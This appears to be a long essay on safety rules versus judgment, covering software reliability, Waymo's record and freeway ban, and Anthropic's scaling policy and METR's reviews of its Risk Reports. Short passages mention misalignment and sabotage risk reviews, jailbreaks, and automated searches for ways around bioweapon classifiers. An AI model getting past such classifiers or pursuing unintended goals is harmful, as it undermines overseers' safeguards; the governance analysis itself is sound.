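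Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also can't measure the rate of rare joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Two neural networks trained on similar images of pedestrians may also fail together, at a rate too low to measure.

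Littlewood and Strigini argued that a reasonable observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Even when a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about them, the probability that the next one will be reliable enough is only 11/12, or 92 percent. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the real world.

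Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their main conclusion still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but engineers then have to trust both the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct.

### What fills the gap

Aviation regulators have relied largely on requiring certain development methods. Littlewood and Strigini described this policy as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove the software achieves it, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature, and aviation software has an excellent record of meeting its specifications. But engineers know about that record only because airliners have flown for decades, and learned components have no full specification to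 meet.

Testing can also add to confidence that engineers have for other reasons. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher describes reworking RAND's calculation with colleagues to include this prior confidence. The researcher's reason is that nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence before it drives. Suppose a team is 90 percent sure that its car causes one death per billion miles, but sees a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to one per 10 million. After 30 million miles without a death, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.6 percent.

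This modest test makes a serious flaw unlikely. But a car only as safe as the average human driver would also have a 72 percent chance of completing those miles without a death, so the belief that the car is ten times safer than a person still comes mainly from what the engineers thought beforehand.

Engineers can also design a system so that it needs less testing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes one such design, which pairs a complex program with a second one simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose the complex program fails on 1 in 10,000 occasions, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then at most 1 in 10 million. Engineers can multiply these figures because a program without faults doesn't fail even on difficult cases. They can check the 1 in 10,000 by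 testing the complex program, but the 1 in 1,000 is an opinion they form by studying the simple program and any proof that it is correct.

Some doubt will remain, and someone has to accept it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set a less strict requirement for a system's first years and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than pretend that the technical evidence proves more than it does.

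### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo has the most driving data of any US robotaxi company, so its cars are a good test of how much a measured record can show about safety. By the end of June 2026, they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that in the company's comparison with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or worse.

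The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied an earlier period of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68 percent reduction in crashes that a person would normally report to the police and an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes.

This comparison required judgment too. Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore decided which robotaxi crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22 percent of the 736 crashes from all companies, and 64 of those they kept involved driverless Waymo cars. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200, so the result would reverse only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than 130 Waymo crashes.

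The average also combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent above the human rate, though the sample was small. If a regulator required a crash rate no higher than half the human rate, Waymo would pass in Phoenix and fail in San Francisco.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and the cars kept entering construction zones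 after Waymo's corrections. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's good record is compatible with the ban. The company had carried passengers on California freeways for only a year, and its cars meet construction closures so rarely that even very dangerous behavior there would hardly change the average. A regulator could not get reliable statistics on deaths in construction zones until several people had died. The cars had repeatedly entered closed roads and the first fix hadn't worked, and the department acted on that more direct evidence.

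The ban may also lead to injuries, because many passengers will travel in human-driven cars instead, and Waymo's cars may be safer on freeways overall. The overall crash figures can't show whether they are. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and California officials will have to judge whether it has.

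### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo also uses judgment internally, although it measures a great deal. Favarò and colleagues, who work there, published twelve criteria that the company considers before releasing new software. Some concern the work itself, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis, dealt with known bugs and assessed the risk of cyberattack. Others concern how the car drives, and these combine measurements with decisions:

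| Criterion | What Waymo measures | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results against a reference driver in simulated conflicts | The passing score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collisions | Crashes per million miles, from driving and simulation | How to adjust the human rate to make the comparison fair |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops badly or gets stranded | Acceptable rates for a fleet of the planned size |
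| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks a traffic rule | How to turn each law into a requirement they can test |
| Severe crashes | Performance in scenarios that could badly injure someone | Whether the set of scenarios is complete enough |

At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, who proposes a target and later reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the proposals and reports, and recommends whether to release the software. A safety board approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder for managers to loosen one after seeing a bad result.

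No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up all the risks in one figure, so the board weighs them together. Missing one target doesn't automatically stop a release, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block one. The board also decides how to release the software, and can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or cap the miles driven in each city. Suppose the board thinks new software might cause a serious injury as often as once in 5 million miles. If it allows only 500,000 miles at first, the expected number of serious injuries is at most 0.1, and engineers can compare the cars' behavior with their predictions before the board allows more miles.

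This process resembles a safety case more than a fixed rule, and Waymo writes a safety case to explain and challenge it. But outsiders can't check the targets, the most important part, because Favarò and colleagues leave them out. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. The owners, the committee, the board and the safety-case reviewers all work for the company. After the freeway incidents, the public couldn't tell whether the cars had met a target that was too loose or Waymo had no target for construction closures.

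### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act and for general-purpose AI

European law also leaves the level of acceptable risk open. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, until it "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A company selling software that reads head scans would therefore have to choose a maximum miss rate before testing, and the authorities could still dispute its choice.

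The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws.

Setting and verifying a safety threshold is even harder for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list everything people will do with them. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on the probability of particular harms, such as a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. A developer that sets such a limit in advance can't easily change its mind about how much risk is acceptable after seeing an estimate. It can also compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks by measuring both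 in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

A major objection to strict risk limits is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers know little about who might misuse a model or how well society would defend itself. A strict limit would also give a company a reason to lower its estimate instead of the risk. The baseline for measuring risk is also open to dispute. If developers count only the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause, each can justify reckless decisions by pointing to those of its competitors.

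Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, for example, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds. For now, they want developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. A developer can test whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen much more easily than it can estimate how many people would die as a result.

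## How AI developers' fixed capability thresholds worked in practice

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first AI developer's policy built on capability thresholds. The policy therefore has the longest record of whether a rule written in advance still holds when the developer's models reach the threshold.

### The if-then policy of 2023

When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its models could do little except chat, so it was making rules for dangers that didn't exist yet. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely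 undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, broadened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

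Anthropic made other parts of the policy more flexible at the same time. After only a year, it stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds, which made this part of the policy closer to a safety case than a fixed rule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

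The policy first had a large effect in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model wouldn't help people with basic scientific training produce chemical or biological weapons. It had no proof that the model would, but it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The threshold worked well here because Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act and could afford the safeguards.

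That same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, not from the few employees who might steal one. This is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change its own rule just when it has to comply.

Adopting a safeguard also didn't guarantee that it was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that a setting meant for internal use had turned off the biological weapons classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors. The same setting turned off the logs, which helps explain why nobody noticed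 for almost a year. Anthropic itself later disclosed the failure and found no evidence of misuse.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026, after finding the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

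Anthropic's staff had to interpret mixed evidence to decide whether their rule's condition was met, because no instrument measures how much a chatbot would help a would-be poisoner. This is a problem for one reply to the regress argument, which is that a good rule leaves people only easy decisions, such as reading a temperature gauge.

The later safeguards were also hard for one developer to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state-backed thieves was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had shown little interest in requiring all developers to provide such protection. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

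The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against most state-backed theft, which the old policy had reserved for ASL-4, is now a recommendation for the industry. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

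Anthropic also stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models would require, an approach it now considers too rigid. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as one.

### Whether hard commitments distort judgment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. His main argument for the change is that everyone who assesses a model has a reason to find that it hasn't crossed a threshold if finding that it has would force the company to stop for years. Carmakers similarly have a reason to assign a lower integrity level when a higher one would make a system more expensive.

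By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against state-backed thieves by then without a pause or something close to one, and he didn't think Anthropic should pause alone. In his experience, a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Because of the ASL-3 rule, many departments cooperated on stopping jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have done this as well without the policy. He thinks the higher levels mostly distorted how people planned and assessed risk.

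Critics replied that a policy was never a real rule if the company dropped it once it became a constraint. Some recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as a firm commitment, and said that people had relied on it when choosing where to work. If the company could change the policy whenever its leaders disagreed with the result, their opinion at the time decided whether it would pause. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected major revisions, and that METR's first article on such policies had suggested an escape clause.

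The escape clause supports both sides to some extent. The promise was never unconditional, but in 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, so early readers had good reason to take the promise seriously. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They still prefer the rewrite to leaving the promise in place. They think Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had honored the promise, and would have had a reason to understate the risk its models added if it had used the escape clause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

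Karnofsky's argument about incentives is convincing, but it applies to rules that a company enforces on itself. A regulator that set the threshold and judged the evidence would have much less reason to find that a model was below it. Anthropic was in the position of Lawrence Mulloy at NASA, who both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, but Anthropic announced its change publicly and explained why.

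### A survey of 16 employees

Risk Reports were supposed to make Anthropic's judgments easier to check, and the first one shows how much depended on those judgments. In it, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of working independently that those tests could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

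METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 30 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people enter any figure.

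Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who gave high answers can lower the total but not raise it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question. In the first version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and it expected the company to correct the report.

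The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff. According to its introduction, their answers were a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". In METR's earlier trial, developers had badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

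METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing that. For example, it might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people chose what to study.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR (2026) had also based some of its confidence on weeks of use without a major incident in a separate March review of whether the same model might sabotage its users.

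Evidence from public use can later show that a release turned out well, but the people who approved this one had only the survey and some internal measurements. METR saw some of that internal evidence and found it useful but not sufficient. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything from it.

### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

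The gap METR had pointed out soon mattered, because Anthropic's next difficult decision concerned acceleration. The company worries that AI could speed up the development of better AI, so that other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. It has had a capability threshold for this since 2024 but has repeatedly changed the definition:

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
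|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or it can dramatically speed up progress |
| February 2026 | AI can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to AI |

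Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision also covered the case in which AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the threshold was meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The company admitted that the threshold had been hard to define, and it may simply have been correcting a poor definition. But the new definition took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the next Risk Report, and outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a convenient change when a company writes the rule it has to follow.

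In that report, published on August 14, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

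Other internal measures didn't settle the matter. Anthropic had built a test from 449 real problems in its own research, and estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent. 吕 reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, lower than the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8 percent, even though Mythos 5 ranked higher on the company's overall index of ability.

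The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but hadn't done so when the report came out (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR reviewed parts of it anyway. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that the models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. If so, the conclusion will become less reliable as the models improve. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of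 the report.

METR had much better access for its November work on acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

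The answer depended heavily on the measure:

| What the figure measures | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's informal reports of how much AI helps them | About 12 times |
| METR's main estimate of the pace of improvement | About 2 times |
| Range under different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same pace when models from other companies are included | 1.4 times |

The two figures can be consistent, because making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that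 factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra puts the speedup needed today at perhaps ten times.

METR's results are harder to reconcile with a fixed threshold because reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Readers also couldn't properly check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, though METR was able to disclose the redactions.

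### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

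The policy allows this, because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Including expected progress helps because a company that waited for firm measurements might act too late. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Anthropic could have made the same forecast in August, when it already thought it might have passed a factor of two. The numerical threshold narrowed the disagreement to whether progress had doubled, but Anthropic's executives still had to decide whether it had.

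Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. It now has to get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model meeting the threshold, and it would have to delay if it clearly had the lead. Otherwise it relies mainly on the goals in its roadmap. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, a dramatic acceleration would have called for security against state-backed theft, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked that security. It dropped the promise less than nine months before it said it had met the new threshold.

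The roadmap gives some indication of whether nonbinding goals can do the same job. By October 19, Anthropic had met one goal early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had postponed the deadline for early work on extreme security measures from May to September, then reported that it had broadly met that goal. It had also dropped a goal for checking that its models follow the company's published principles, partly because one of the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

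Anthropic had not yet finished one important goal for this threshold. It plans to have complete records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for sabotage and other threats. The target date was January 1, 2027, several weeks after the company said it had met the threshold. A binding rule would have made the company either finish that work or pause. Because the goal was public but not binding, outsiders could see the delay, but the company did not have to do anything more.

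### Who decides at other companies

By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the closest comparisons. Both contain capability thresholds, and in both cases people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed one. The table uses the 2025 versions of their frameworks:

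| Company | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with internal and sometimes outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, who run tests designed to give early warning | Internal governance bodies, which must approve the safety case before general release |

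At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already impose. This is a useful check because that argument is the easiest for a company in a race to accept. OpenAI has an exception similar to Anthropic's old escape clause. In 2025 it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to disclose the adjustment publicly and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

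In all of these arrangements, someone with a stake in the company makes the final decision. Waymo also approves its own releases, but regulators can take its cars off the freeway after an incident. Until recently, AI developers had no comparable regulator for the catastrophic risks their frameworks cover.

### What the law requires

California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, but neither state sets the thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, follow its own framework, and make no materially false statements about the risk. It could still weaken a threshold, but it must publish any major change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework, so its voluntary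 policy can go further than the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally gives them 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. One of Karnofsky's critics cited this provision against the claim that no regulation came close to requiring a pause. The provision does constrain developers, but they write their own criteria, so its strictness depends on what European regulators are willing to challenge.

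Laws also need a rule for which developers they cover. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators can check these figures far more easily than a model's ability to help build a weapon. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and Anthropic accepts that lawmakers may need a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Lawmakers would then face the ambiguity that led Anthropic to rewrite its own policy.

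### A fixed waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), under which developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

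A waiting period is easier to enforce than most capability thresholds because a regulator only has to count days. If every developer were legally required to observe one, a cautious company wouldn't fall behind by doing so, which answers Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. The proposed length is also realistic for an outside assessment. METR's November investigation took 77 days, and its review of the February Risk Report took 52 days from the official start to the final drafts.

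Someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger". A developer could try to avoid the 90-day wait by releasing several smaller improvements or arguing that a new model was only slightly better. Anthropic's own measures gave conflicting results on whether Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at all. Waiting also doesn't guarantee an answer. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported took longer than the gap between models and still gave an ambiguous result. If the evidence were equally unclear after 90 days, officials would have to decide whether to block the next training run without knowing how dangerous it was.

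## How engineers learn judgment, and how AI assistance affects it

Officials who had to rule on a training run from unclear evidence would need good judgment, and so would the engineers advising them. Kant thought nobody could teach judgment. Davis believes it is the most important thing engineering schools teach, and that instructors would teach it better if they were clearer about what it is. Students can learn what engineers know from books or recorded lectures, but to learn to act as engineers do, they have to solve problems, work in labs, write reports and discuss the results under people who already do these things well.

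Davis argues from experience and cites no experiment. He notes that chess has 13-year-old champions while engineering has no similar prodigies. This fits his view, but it might only mean that engineering takes longer to study.

He also wants teachers to explain what each technical standard is for, instead of telling students to learn it or fail. For example, engineers must test a detector on different images from the ones they trained it on. A student who knows only this rule might randomly split the frames of one video between the training and test sets. Because neighboring frames are nearly identical, many test images would then closely match the training images. If the student knew that the test is meant to measure how well the detector works on new scenes, they would keep all the frames from each video in the same set.

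American engineering schools have to teach judgment to keep their accreditation. Under ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), graduates must be able to run experiments, interpret data and "use engineering judgment to draw conclusions". They must also make informed judgments about their ethical responsibilities and complete a major design project with several constraints. ABET defines "engineering design" and "team" but not "engineering judgment", so each school has to decide what counts as engineering judgment.

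### Open-ended problems and supervision

Many engineering courses consist of textbook problems with one right answer. *Results from Understanding and Scaffolding the Productive Beginnings of Engineering Judgment* (Johnson, Johnson and Swenson, 2026) describes a project that gives students open-ended problems instead. In one, students design pipes to carry water from a lake to a greenhouse as cheaply as possible while avoiding certain areas. Instructors grade how well students justify their choices as well as the final answer.

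In *A taxonomy of emerging engineering modeling judgment in undergraduate engineering courses*, Swenson, Johnson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 34 interviews with undergraduates who had solved such problems. The students showed the beginnings of four judgment skills: making assumptions, checking whether assumptions and results are reasonable, deciding when to override a calculated answer, and deciding when and how to use software. Some of them made assumptions or overrode answers without giving a reason. The study doesn't show whether the problems improved the students' judgment, because the researchers didn't compare them with students who had solved only textbook problems.

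Johnson and colleagues also interviewed 11 students from teams that build real machines outside class. These students sometimes took assumptions from a teammate, a former member or the team's wiki. Engineers at companies also inherit assumptions, and they may not know which conditions an inherited number was meant for.

Students like the open-ended problems. *Understanding and Scaffolding the Productive Beginnings of Engineering Judgment in Undergraduate Students* (Caserto, Swenson and Johnson, 2024) reports 292 survey responses from 12 courses. About 65 percent agreed that the problem had helped them understand the course material, and 12 percent disagreed. But people are poor judges of their own progress, and understanding the material isn't the same as having judgment. The researchers also gave a similar exam question to one class that had worked on an open-ended problem and to the previous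 year's class, which hadn't, but they were still analyzing the answers in 2024.

In the same project, researchers recorded more than 28 hours of meetings in which a professor reviewed student teams' requirements for a pool lift. Each team submitted its work in person five times, and the professor gave more or less help depending on what the students could already do. This is the kind of teaching Davis has in mind, but the recordings don't show whether it led to better decisions later. It also takes a lot of instructors' time, and five instructors interviewed for the project worried mainly about the workload and whether the method would work with larger classes.

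### Learning from failures, real and imagined

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian, argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that engineers learn more from failures than from successes, because a structure that stands doesn't show how close it is to falling. One of his cases is the 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The builders instead used two sets of shorter rods, which hung the lower walkway from the upper one and doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. A student who works out why this small change was deadly learns to trace how loads pass through a structure.

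Some experimental evidence supports Petroski. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance*, trained some firefighters with cases in which errors had serious consequences and others with cases that crews had handled well. They found some evidence that the cases with errors were better training. But the warning signs of a failure look obvious to anyone who knows the ending. A teacher can reduce this problem by stopping the story before the accident and asking students what they would do next.

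Simulated incidents let people practice making decisions under pressure. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott et al., 2006) is a study of maternity staff in Bristol, England, who rehearsed emergencies together. After the training began, the rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from about 27 to 14 per 10,000 births. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed, since the study only compared the periods before and after. A robotaxi company could similarly rehearse a crash, with incomplete video and reporters calling. This might have shown Cruise that its incident playbook took too much manual work to follow.

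The premortem, Klein's exercise of imagining that a project has failed, is cheaper. Its supporters tend to misreport the 30 percent figure they often cite for its benefit. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, a 1989 experiment found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The researchers didn't check whether the reasons were any good, but Klein later described the result as a 30 percent improvement in correctly identifying reasons.

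The best evidence comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), who randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Independent experts found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible. These teams were also better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of its statistical tests.

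Practitioners also report good results, though their evidence is weaker. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviews 39 premortems at a nuclear site. On the projects with complete risk registers, 313 of the 425 recorded risks came from premortems. But the teams held the premortem first, so later reviews could add only what it had missed. Those reviews, which went through each project part by part, still found the other 112 risks. A premortem should therefore supplement a systematic analysis rather than replace it.

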